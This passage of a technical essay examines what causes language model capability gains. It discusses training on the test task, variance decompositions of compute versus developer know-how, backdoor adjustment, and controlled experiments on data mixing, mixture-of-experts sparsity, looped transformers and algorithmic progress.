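A is a model's accuracy, C is its training compute, and r is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. c_e is the value of log C at which scores start to rise. The "max" keeps the predicted score flat below c_e, and each unit of log C above it adds α. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, and does not stand for parameter count here. θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. ε is the part of the score that the formula doesn't predict.

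The newer models' advantage over the older ones was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Moving the cutoff between the two groups to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference. All the newer models were trained with at least 7 × 10^21 FLOP, while many of the older ones used far less, so some of the advantage of being recent looks like an effect of compute on a plot that ignores dates.

The formula uses the simplifying assumption that newness adds the same number of points at every model size, but it still accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores.

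### Giving every model the same coaching

Retraining all 56 models on the same text would cost far too much, and most developers don't publish how much test-like text they used. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model further training on similar questions before testing it. They fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, with three passes through each set.

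The older models improved a lot, some of them from chance accuracy to well above it. The newer ones gained little, presumably because they had already trained on plenty of similar material. At equal compute, the difference between older and newer models became small and statistically insignificant on both tests. The ranking also changed. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved 21.

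The researchers then tried to produce the gap themselves. They fine-tuned copies of the larger of the older models on the practice sets and compared them with the originals. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When both groups received further practice, the advantage disappeared. This shows that practice can create a gap of the right size, but not that it caused the one between the older and newer models.

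There is more direct evidence for MMLU, and it doesn't require fine-tuning. The usual version of the test lists four answers and asks for a letter. A cloze version doesn't show the model the list. Instead, researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable as its choice. On this version, the newer models had no significant advantage.

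Two other tests, ARC Challenge (school-level questions) and HellaSwag (common sense), normally use the cloze format, where the old and new models already scored about the same. Rewriting the same questions in the lettered format produced a gap between old and new models about as large as the one on MMLU. If the newer models had memorized leaked questions, they should have done better in both formats. They seem to have become better at answering with a letter, without knowing much more.

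Raw scores can also mislead when models are grouped by training language. At equal compute, models trained on English and Chinese beat those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. After the same fine-tuning, that gap closed too, so the raw scores are not good evidence that Chinese text teaches mathematics.

On some harder tests, the coaching explained less:

| Test | Share of the newer models' advantage that disappeared | Is the rest statistically significant? |
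|---|---|---|
| MMLU and GSM8K | Nearly all | No |
| GPQA (science) and MuSR (reasoning) | Nearly all | No |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40% | No |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 33% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (MMLU with ten options) | 19% | Yes |

The practice set may have been a poor match for the last two. Most of its multiple-choice questions had four options, and when the researchers cut MMLU-Pro's questions down to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Because the gap didn't disappear, some of what newer models gained may still be a real improvement in data or design.

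### What the causal reading assumes

In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give the causal graph behind their argument. In it, a model's recency affects its compute, its amount of training on the test task (T) and its accuracy. Compute also affects T and accuracy, and T affects accuracy. Nobody outside the laboratories can observe T, but fine-tuning sets it to the same value for every model, an intervention the researchers write as do(T = t).

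That works only if fine-tuning after pre-training has much the same effect as mixing the same material into pre-training. The gains from practice must also level off, so that a model that has already had a lot ends up performing as well as one that has had none, and the practice set must be large enough to get both to that point.

With these assumptions, scores after fine-tuning give the direct effect of recency, the part that doesn't run through coaching. The change in scores from before to after gives the part that does. In percentage points, with standard errors in brackets, the estimates are:

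| Advantage of newer models at equal compute | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Through training on the test task | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| By any other route | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The GSM8K estimate of zero has a standard error of 3.2, so the true advantage could be about six points in either direction. On mathematics, the data are therefore consistent with both no other improvement and a fairly large one.

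Fine-tuning might also have equalized the groups by damaging the newer models. At the usual learning rate, it made several of them worse, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the researchers reduced the rate tenfold for those. They then tested for remaining damage on MMLU by giving each newer model the best of five learning rates while the older ones kept their original settings. The gap moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones, which is some evidence against this explanation.

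In this graph, the arrow from compute to T matters most for the question of scale. A larger dataset probably contains more test-like text because it contains more of everything. To that extent, T is a mediator, and the adjusted scores leave out the part of compute's effect that comes from training on more test-like text.

### The threshold moves, but compute still matters

Fine-tuning on practice questions also changed the amount of compute at which abilities seemed to appear. The researchers refitted this threshold at several stages of fine-tuning, using only the older models. Without fine-tuning, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, close to the compute for Pythia 410M. The threshold fell by a factor of about 17, although pre-training was unchanged. Results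 on GSM8K were similar.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored MMLU with the continuous Brier score, both older and newer models still improved sharply between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, so harsh marking, which is Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of such jumps, doesn't account for this one. ARC and HellaSwag scores also jumped in that range under the Brier score when the questions used lettered answers. In cloze format they showed no jump, even when answers were marked simply right or wrong. The sudden improvement was in answering lettered questions. Smaller models are poor at this and strongly tend to choose A.

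Scale and MMLU accuracy were more closely related after the practice questions than before. Beforehand, a straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of compute had an R² of 0.63, meaning that it accounted for 63% of the variation between models. Afterwards, the R² was 0.95.

None of the Pythia models, from 70 million parameters to 12 billion, beat guessing on the ordinary MMLU. With equal coaching, their scores rose with size, along much the same trend as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Because all the Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, this is good evidence that adding parameters raises the score of a coached model. Differences in coaching between families had exaggerated the effect of scale in some comparisons and hidden it in this one.

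Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B used similar training compute, although Llama 3 8B had about a ninth of the parameters and was trained on seven and a half times as many tokens. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the two models also performed similarly. Unlike Gopher and Chinchilla, this pair fits the view that the split between parameters and tokens hardly matters, but a single pair of models from different years can't establish it.

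### Ability or adaptability?

König and colleagues call the method powerful but object that it changes the question. Researchers wanted to know how pre-training affects what a model can do, but after fine-tuning they are measuring how readily the model adapts to the test. Pythia 410M can't do MMLU as released, so by Wei and colleagues' definition the ability is absent. The ability "appears" at that size only after fine-tuning, which produces a different model.

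The objection is stronger for mathematics than for MMLU. The practice set for GSM8K contains about 200 million tokens of mathematics problems, and a model could learn a good deal of mathematics from them. Fine-tuning would then teach the ability rather than reveal one the model already had. The MMLU practice questions may teach some facts too, but the MMLU cloze results support the same conclusion without extra training.

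The adjusted comparison is still better for a causal question about scale, because it holds fixed the amount of practice, which otherwise varies between laboratories. Its result should be reported as a finding about models that have all had the same practice. More compute raises their scores, and the amount of practice a model needs to beat guessing depends on its scale. Testing models after practice is realistic, because developers nearly always adapt a base model before releasing it. The original threshold is better for predicting what an unadapted model will do.

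### Dividing progress into shares

Other researchers have studied existing models instead of training their own, which lets them include many more models. An early example is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024). They related compute to test scores by an S-shaped curve, and assumed that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that these differences in efficiency come mainly from training models for the test tasks.

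Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of the difference between models comes from compute and how much from know-how. They gathered MMLU-Pro scores and compute figures for 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 and fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log c + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and c is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of y, which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. Each of three release periods has its own δ, which represents progress shared by the whole field. Each major developer has its own ν, the "secret sauce", and smaller developers are grouped by size. ε is the remaining variation specific to each model.

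A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model from 30% to about 49%. The researchers then divided the variation in log-odds among the factors:

| | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 32% | 45% |
| Shared progress and developer together | 21% | 19% |
| Unexplained | 47% | 36% |

Across all four samples, including separate ones for the major developers' large and small models, shared progress explained 3% to 10% of the variation, and the developer explained 14% to 34%.

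Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This much larger figure is easy to confuse with the ones above, but it refers to the predicted score of the best model in each period, not to the variation among models. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods. Compute rose about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 factors of ten. At 0.79 per factor of ten, that alone would raise the log-odds by 2.9. The actual rise was smaller because GPT-4.5 was less efficient than its date and developer would suggest.

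That calculation relies on outside estimates of GPT-4.5's compute from the website LifeArchitect.ai, because OpenAI hasn't published the figure. With models that relied on such estimates left out, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model of the last period, and compute's contribution fell from 2.9 to 1.5, though it was still the largest contribution.

### Why a share of variance is not a causal share

The 32% that compute explains depends on which models are in the sample, so it doesn't mean that compute is 32% of the reason models differ in general.

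How much of the variance a factor explains depends on how much the factor varies in the sample, as well as on its effect. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a score, good training text adds another 10, and half the models at each level of compute have good text. In a sample with equal numbers of models at 10^21, 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, compute explains 89% of the variance in scores. Among only the models at 10^24 and 10^25, it explains 50%, though its effect on any model is the same. In the real data, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. A factor that never varies explains none of the variance, even if it is necessary, as with human writing in a sample where every model trained on it.

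The effects of causes that rise together are also hard to separate. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Suppose compute alone explains 60% of the variance, release date alone explains 50%, and the two together explain 70%. Compute adds 60 percentage points if it goes in first and 20 if it goes in second, so it gets 40. Date adds 50 or 10, so it gets 30. This splits the overlap fairly, but date would get its 30 points even if it had no effect and was only correlated with compute.

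The labels are also broader than they sound. Mertens and colleagues count fine-tuning strategies and high-quality datasets as possible ingredients of the secret sauce, so a developer that trains its models for multiple-choice tests will seem to have better technology. If most developers start doing this in the same year, the gains will appear in the regression as shared progress. The leaderboard that supplied most of the data includes 770 models built on 211 base models. Two fine-tuned versions of one base model have the same or nearly the same compute in this dataset, so any difference in their scores has to be attributed to something other than compute.

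The slope of 0.79 is closer to a causal quantity than any of the shares, since it describes what happens when compute changes. But among the major developers, the slope was 1.10 for models with below-median compute and 0.47 for those above the median, so an average over both groups is a poor guide to what another tenfold increase in compute would do for a large model.

### Closing the back door

Interpreting the slope as a causal effect requires adjusting for the right variables, and Pearl's backdoor criterion gives a rule for choosing them. In a causal graph, a backdoor path is any path between cause and effect that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. Such a path can create a correlation without causation. The chosen variables must block every backdoor path, and the cause must not affect any of them. If they meet these conditions and the graph is right, the adjustment formula uses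 them to give the causal effect.

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied how training data affects the facts a model predicts. They gave BERT and similar models sentences with a missing word, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker, and investigated why each model chose the word it did. One possible explanation was that a model picks the name that appears most often alongside the subject, whatever the sentence means. For example, it might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because many sentences mention both.

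The treatment is whether a name is the subject's most frequent companion, and the confounder is the number of times the two names appear together. The most frequent companion usually has a high count, which can affect the answer in other ways because the text is more likely to state the fact outright. Elazar and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs of names into five bands by count and compared pairs within each band. They matched every top companion with the second most frequent one for the same subject and sentence. To test whether a model ignores the meaning of a sentence, they added 194 sentence patterns that take the same type of answer but express a different relation, such as "was sold to" in place of "is a product of".

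They tested two other shortcuts in the same way. The estimated effects, in percentage points, are the increases in the chance that the model gives the answer the shortcut predicts:

| Possible shortcut | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence was in the training text | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| The word is the most common one with this phrasing | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| The word is the most common companion of this subject | 18.5 | 19.8 |

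So the composition of the data has its own effect on behaviour, and in this one comparison the larger model relied on companions about as much as the smaller one did. These estimates assume that the researchers' causal graph includes every common cause, and making them requires access to the training text. Elazar and colleagues could search BERT's training text, but RoBERTa's wasn't public, so they trained their own version of RoBERTa on BERT's text.

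The regression by Mertens and colleagues can be read as a backdoor adjustment, though they didn't present it as one. It holds fixed release date and developer, the two most obvious common causes of a model's compute and its score. The slope is causal if nothing else links compute and score. That condition would fail if a developer saved its best text for its largest model in a given year. The regression couldn't detect this because the dataset has no column for text quality.

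### A slope from within one family

Instead of listing confounders, a researcher can compare only models that share a recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this to measure how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling. The project, by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

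score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the scale can compare models that never took the same test.

They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b.

Here k is the effect of compute, and b is what they call algorithmic quality. Fitting both to all the models at once would run into the familiar problem, since compute and methods improved together. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k inside three families, LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, each with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability was therefore falling by a factor of

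exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. Mertens and colleagues' figure for shared progress, a factor of 7.5 between their first and last periods, works out at roughly 3.4 a year.

Controlling for the recipe made the comparison cleaner but left very few models to compare. The three families gave values of k of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, these small differences produce very different rates of 5, 4 and 20 times a year. With statistical error included, the rates range from 1, which means no progress, to 50. The effect of compute may also differ between small and large models, as it did in Mertens and colleagues' data, but Ho and colleagues say they had too few models to test this.

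Their k of 0.168 also reflects only one way of using compute. All the Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, so compute increased within that family only because parameter count did. Frontier developers have also increased the number of tokens. If increasing both helps more than increasing parameters alone, k is too low and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high.

Any effect on scores that compute doesn't explain ends up in b, including the effects of better text and of training for the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much models released after November 2023 had raised the best MMLU and GSM8K scores available at each level of compute. After every model had received the same training for the tests, the improvement was only a sixth as large.

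## Experiments that change one factor at a time

In Ho and colleagues' formula, a better method adds the same amount of capability at every level of compute. Data on finished models are a poor test of that assumption, because developers tend to give their largest models the newest methods and the best text. Researchers can train experimental models that no company would sell, such as a deep network with very few parameters. Most of these models are tiny by current standards, but the researchers know exactly how they differ.

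### Model size and the mix of text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorize biographies of 320,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. The researchers mixed the biographies with ordinary web text, then checked whether a model could complete sentences about these people. The mixing ratio, r, is the share of training tokens that came from the biographies.

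One series of experiments varied model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with the mixing ratio and the number of tokens (32 billion) held fixed. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size, then quickly rose above 60%. The critical size was smaller at higher mixing ratios. Another series varied the ratio, with model size fixed at 70 million parameters. Accuracy stayed near zero from 10% to 25% and improved steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies to learn scored near zero at ratios up to 30%, and 80% at a ratio of 40%. The transitions also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing marking didn't create them.

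The researchers tested whether longer training could make up for a small share of biographies. They trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long at a ratio of 20%. Each biography came up about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. Above a ratio of about 40%, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy rose in proportion to 1/r as the ratio r fell. Below that, it rose much faster, at least exponentially.

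Gu and colleagues' explanation is similar to Huang and colleagues' account of limited capacity. A model has room for M bits of information and does best to fill it with whatever reduces its average loss most per bit. If each fact makes up a share p of the biographies, a bit spent on biographies reduces the loss by r × p. This value is the same for every fact, because all the facts are equally common. Web text is different, since its most useful patterns come first. If the loss on web text falls as A × M^(−α), one more bit spent on it is worth

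(1 − r) × α × A × M^(−α−1),

which shrinks as the model grows. A small model does best to spend all its capacity on web text. Once the value of another bit of web text falls to r × p, the biographies become the better buy, and since they are all worth the same, the model learns nearly all of them over a short range of sizes. Setting the two values equal, and ignoring the slowly changing factor 1 − r, gives

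critical size ∝ (1 / (r × p))^(1/(α+1)).

The researchers estimated α at 0.283 for their web text, so halving the mixing ratio should raise the critical size by about 70%. They tested the formula by making some biographies appear more often than others. The lowest frequency at which a model still learned a biography was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, reasonably close to the predicted 1.28.

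The account also implies that a model can learn more facts from fewer biographies, because discarding some makes the rest more frequent. With 1.28 million biographies and 410 million parameters, accuracy was close to zero. Accuracy was 23.5% when the researchers kept a quarter of the biographies at the same mixing ratio, 39.8% when they kept 56%, and nearly zero when they kept 62.5%. Parameters, tokens and compute were the same throughout, so they don't explain the differences.

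For this task, a given model size is neither necessary nor sufficient. The 70-million-parameter model learned biographies when they made up enough of the training mix, while the 410-million-parameter model failed when each fact was too rare. When the mix was held fixed, however, adding parameters was enough to turn failure into success. Gu and colleagues expect a less obvious jump with natural text, because its facts vary in frequency and each would have its own threshold.

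### Stored parameters and parameters in use

In a dense network, every added parameter also adds compute. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this by replacing the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately, with many alternative versions, called experts, and using only a few of them for each token. A small component called a router selects which ones. The total parameters include all the experts, while the active parameters are only those used for a given token. If the router always selects two experts, for example, adding more experts raises the total parameter count but adds almost no compute and leaves active parameters, training tokens and depth unchanged.

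*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) tested memory separately from reasoning. In the memory task, models trained on phone books of five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. The size of the largest book that a model could recall with at least 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, whether or not it used them all at once. A sparse model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many.

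A counting argument explains why how much a model can memorize depends on its total number of parameters. Suppose a model has to memorize a yes or no for each of n random inputs. There are 2^n possible sets of answers. A model with W parameters of c bits each can take at most 2^(cW) different forms, so it needs at least n/c parameters to cover every case. The argument holds even if the model uses only some of its parameters on each input.

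To test reasoning, models were trained to find the shortest path between two points in a 50-point network. Adding experts didn't consistently help, but widening a dense model did. The same paper proves that a one-layer sparse model needs a minimum width to always tell whether a two-step path connects two points, no matter how many experts it has. The proof covers one-layer models only.

Language models trained on about 65 billion tokens showed a similar split. Sparse models roughly matched dense models with the same total parameters on tests of factual recall, but did worse on mathematics and common sense. The sparse models also had a larger gap in accuracy between mathematics problems from training and new ones, which suggests that they relied more on memorized solutions.

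Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) held training compute fixed instead in *Parameters vs FLOPs*. At every budget they tried, sparser models reached a lower loss, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern in separate runs. The best sparse models had more total parameters and fewer active ones. Because each token took less compute to process, they also trained on more tokens within the same budget. The lower loss is the joint effect of these three changes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of total parameters.

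When Abnar and colleagues limited the total parameter count as well, making the model sparser eventually stopped helping because too few parameters were active. On most of their tests, a model's error rate depended on its loss, regardless of its sparsity. But on reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. Abnar and colleagues suspect that sparse models do too little computation per token for such questions, but say that this needs further analysis.

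Adding experts can make a model worse at mathematical word problems. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained 16-layer models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer. When width and the number of experts in use were held fixed, each increase in the total number of experts lowered the training loss and improved recall of trivia. Scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, rose up to a point and then declined. Reinforcement learning and taking the majority answer among 128 attempts both raised the scores, but the decline remained.

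At equal training loss, models that used more experts per token did better at mathematics, so loss doesn't screen off active parameters from mathematical ability. Du and colleagues couldn't have found this, because all their models shared one architecture.

The decline may be due to a shortage of text. Because the dataset was fixed, each expert trained on fewer tokens as more experts were added. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 tokens per total parameter, which for this dataset is a model of about 6 billion parameters. Nakamura and colleagues expect the best number of experts to rise with more text. Their result is therefore evidence that adding parameters can hurt performance when the amount of text doesn't grow with them, but it doesn't show that large sparse models are bad at mathematics.

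The division between memory and reasoning is also not firm. Nakamura and colleagues class HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, as memorization, while Jelassi and colleagues class it as common-sense reasoning. Recalling phone book entries clearly tests memory and finding shortest paths clearly tests reasoning, but most benchmarks test a mixture of the two.

### Depth without more parameters

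Larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more steps in which to work out an answer. A looped transformer gets the additional steps without additional parameters, by passing its output back through the same layers. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compared looped models with two kinds of ordinary model, one with the same number of parameters and one with the same number of processing steps. They trained them to add up to 32 three-digit numbers and give the answer directly, without written working. On sums of 32 numbers, the results were:

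| Network | Distinct layers | Processing steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 | 1 | 0.0% |
| One layer, run 12 times | 1 | 12 | 99.6% |
| Three layers | 3 | 3 | 60.7% |
| Three layers, run 4 times | 3 | 12 | 96.6% |
| Twelve layers | 12 | 12 | 100% |

This task doesn't require the parameters of 12 layers, since one layer run repeatedly does almost as well with a twelfth as many. One layer run once is not enough. Looping adds both depth and compute, so the table doesn't show which one helps, though depth is the obvious explanation. Zhao and colleagues' one-layer counting networks are better evidence that depth itself matters, because widening them added compute but didn't help.

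Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. The full model had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. The scores are percentages averaged over groups of tests. Variable tracking means following simple assignments such as "c = a" to find a value.

| Model | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Questions with a text supplied | Word problems | Variable tracking |
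|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run 6 times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

The models in the first two rows have the same parameters and differ only in the number of passes. The last two rows keep depth and compute per token the same and change only the number of distinct parameters. Looping closed about half the gap between the small and the full model on questions answered from memory, and about three-quarters of it on word problems. On variable tracking, the looped model did better than the full model. Parameters therefore seem to matter most for storing facts, as in the phone-book experiment.

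In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the depth of 24 layers the same, but added a penalty during training that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. Perplexity hardly changed, at 7.38, but the score on word problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4, and variable tracking rose from 47.5 to 57.2. But a weaker penalty lowered the variable-tracking score to 42.5, so differences of a few points in these experiments are weak evidence.

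Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what looping costs in loss. They trained 116 models, all 20 layers deep when the repeated layers are counted each time. At a given width, the models had nearly the same compute per token and differed in how many of their layers were distinct. The loss followed

L = E + A / (N_once + m^φ × N_loop)^α + B / D^β,

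where N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, N_loop is the number in the repeated block, and m is the number of passes. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new layers. If φ were 0, repeating it would achieve nothing. The estimate was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block four times therefore makes its parameters worth about 1.9 times their number, while the compute for that block goes up fourfold. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but costs as much to train as one with a billion.

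This is good evidence that parameter count reduces the loss by itself. In ladders such as the GPT-3 series, depth and compute rise with the number of parameters, so either could be responsible for the lower loss. In these runs, depth and compute stayed almost constant, and models with fewer distinct parameters still predicted text less well. The looped model had a higher loss by about the same amount in a check that used 20 times the compute of the largest of the 116 runs.

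Looped models have also done well at larger sizes. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduces models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that match models with up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. The looped models run their layers four times and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, so comparing them with other developers' models changes much more than the parameter count. Based on controlled experiments, which are more useful here, the paper attributes the advantage to better use of stored knowledge rather than an increase in the amount stored. This fits Saunshi and colleagues' results.

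### What the text has to contain

Few-shot prompting depends on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. People often attribute this ability to scale. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) describes experiments that varied the training data instead. In-context learning appeared when the data contained many rare kinds of item and were bursty, meaning that an item tended to occur in clusters separated by long gaps. It was stronger when an item's meaning could change with context.

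If an item is rare and its meaning varies, a model gains little by storing one fixed answer for it, but can often find the answer in the context. In some of the experiments, models either learned from context or stored answers in their parameters. They did both when the data had a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare, as with words in a language.

The same kinds of data didn't produce in-context learning in recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. In these experiments, in-context learning appeared only when a transformer was trained on suitable data. Natural language has the right properties, so every model in an ordinary scaling plot is trained on data that has them, and the plot can't show their effect.

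Other researchers asked how small a capable model can be if its training text is simple enough. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained models on TinyStories (2023), a collection of short stories limited to words that young children know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters could write fluent, coherent stories of the same kind. In 2024, Muckatira and colleagues trained models of up to 165 million parameters on text with a simplified vocabulary. On tests in equally simple language, these models did about as well as models six times their size trained on unrestricted text.

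So a large model isn't necessary for fluent writing in a narrow domain. But simplifying the language makes both the training text and the task easier, so these results don't show that better text would let a small model do everything a large one does. The small models also depended on much larger ones, which wrote the TinyStories collection they were trained on.

### Methods that pay off at scale

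The effect of a new method can also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tests this by comparing transformers with the LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard before them. It defines the gain from a new method as the factor f(C) by which the method reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. The new method needs only C/f(C) to reach the loss that the old one reaches with compute C.

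Their transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and their LSTMs up to 20.5 million. To reach a loss 3.4 above the estimated minimum, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. To reach a loss 2.5 above it, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. A little algebra shows where such a pattern comes from. Suppose the loss above the minimum is a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

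f(C) = constant × C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents are equal, the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If β is larger, that factor grows with compute. If α/β is 0.8, the factor grows by nearly 60% for every tenfold increase in compute.

Most other improvements behaved like the case with equal exponents. Gundlach and colleagues built an older style of transformer by undoing four changes made since 2017, including one to how the network marks each word's position. As compute increased, the loss of the old and new versions fell at nearly the same rate, so those changes reduce the compute needed by a roughly constant factor.

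The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023. They estimate that, at that scale, replacing LSTMs with transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, and dividing compute as Hoffmann and colleagues do, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues do, cuts it by another factor of 3.7. All the improvements whose effect does not change with scale contribute a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, based on hundreds of published models. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues can account for less than a hundredfold gain, even with generous allowances for better text.

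The figure of 352 is much less certain than 7.9 and 29, which come from actual runs. It extrapolates a trend from networks of at most 29 million parameters to far larger budgets, and a small error in either exponent would change it greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Even without the extrapolation, the experiments contradict the assumption that a method saves the same factor at every scale, because the saving grew within the range tested.

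The measured speed of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who invents nothing new and trains the same kind of sparse transformer every year with more compute. The model's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the saving rises with scale, but its efficiency relative to a dense transformer stays at a factor of two.

### When causes interact

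Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. To detect this, a researcher needs all four combinations of two settings. Saunshi and colleagues' results on symbolic arithmetic problems, where guessing gets about 14%, include such a set:

| | Run once | Run four times |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 24.5% | 69.9% |
| Two layers | 54.0% | 73.6% |

A second layer adds 29.5 points to the network that runs once, but only 3.7 to the one that runs four times. The interaction is the difference between these effects:

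(73.6 − 69.9) − (54.0 − 24.5) = −25.8 points.

The interaction is negative because the two changes partly substitute for each other. Together they raise the score by 49.1 points, but no single share of that gain belongs to the second layer, because its contribution depends on the order of the changes. Adding the layer raises the score by 29.5 points before the extra passes and by 3.7 after them. The Shapley method from the previous section would average these to 16.6, which is not the effect of adding the layer to the network either with or without the extra passes.

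Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among methods. Multiplying the savings from the individual improvements, including the switch from LSTMs, gives a predicted saving of a factor of 21.7, but combining the improvements in one model gave a factor of 7.9.

In-context learning depends on both the architecture and the training data, and neither produces it alone. Replacing the transformer with a recurrent network removes the ability, and so does removing the burstiness and the rare items from the data. Because either change removes the whole effect, it can't be divided into a percentage due to the architecture and a percentage due to the data.

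Whether credit can be divided at all depends on how the causes combine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple models of progress in AI. In the conventional one,

capability = quality of algorithms × training compute.

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum. If algorithms improve tenfold and compute grows a hundredfold, one-third of the growth in log capability comes from algorithms and two-thirds from compute, whichever changed first. In the other model, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. The simplest formula with this property is

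capability = the smaller of algorithms and compute.

If both factors start at 1, raising only one to 10 brings no improvement, while raising both gives 10. Any share of the improvement credited to one factor could equally be credited to the other. The paper presents this as a deliberately extreme case. Gundlach and colleagues' measurements lie between it and a case where the factors act independently, since transformers saved compute even in very small networks.

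Ten times the parameters may likewise achieve nothing with one mix of text and raise accuracy from near zero to 60% with another.

A small trial can miss a benefit that appears only above a certain scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even hurt performance at small scales and improve it at large ones. Developers keep the methods and data that work in the models they can afford to test, and this selection may explain part of what looks like an effect of size in the history of AI.

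## Mechanisms that could link size to behaviour

Controlled experiments can show that adding a layer caused a network to succeed at a task it had failed, but not how the layer made the difference. A mechanism explains how. In a neural network, it is usually a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out one computation.

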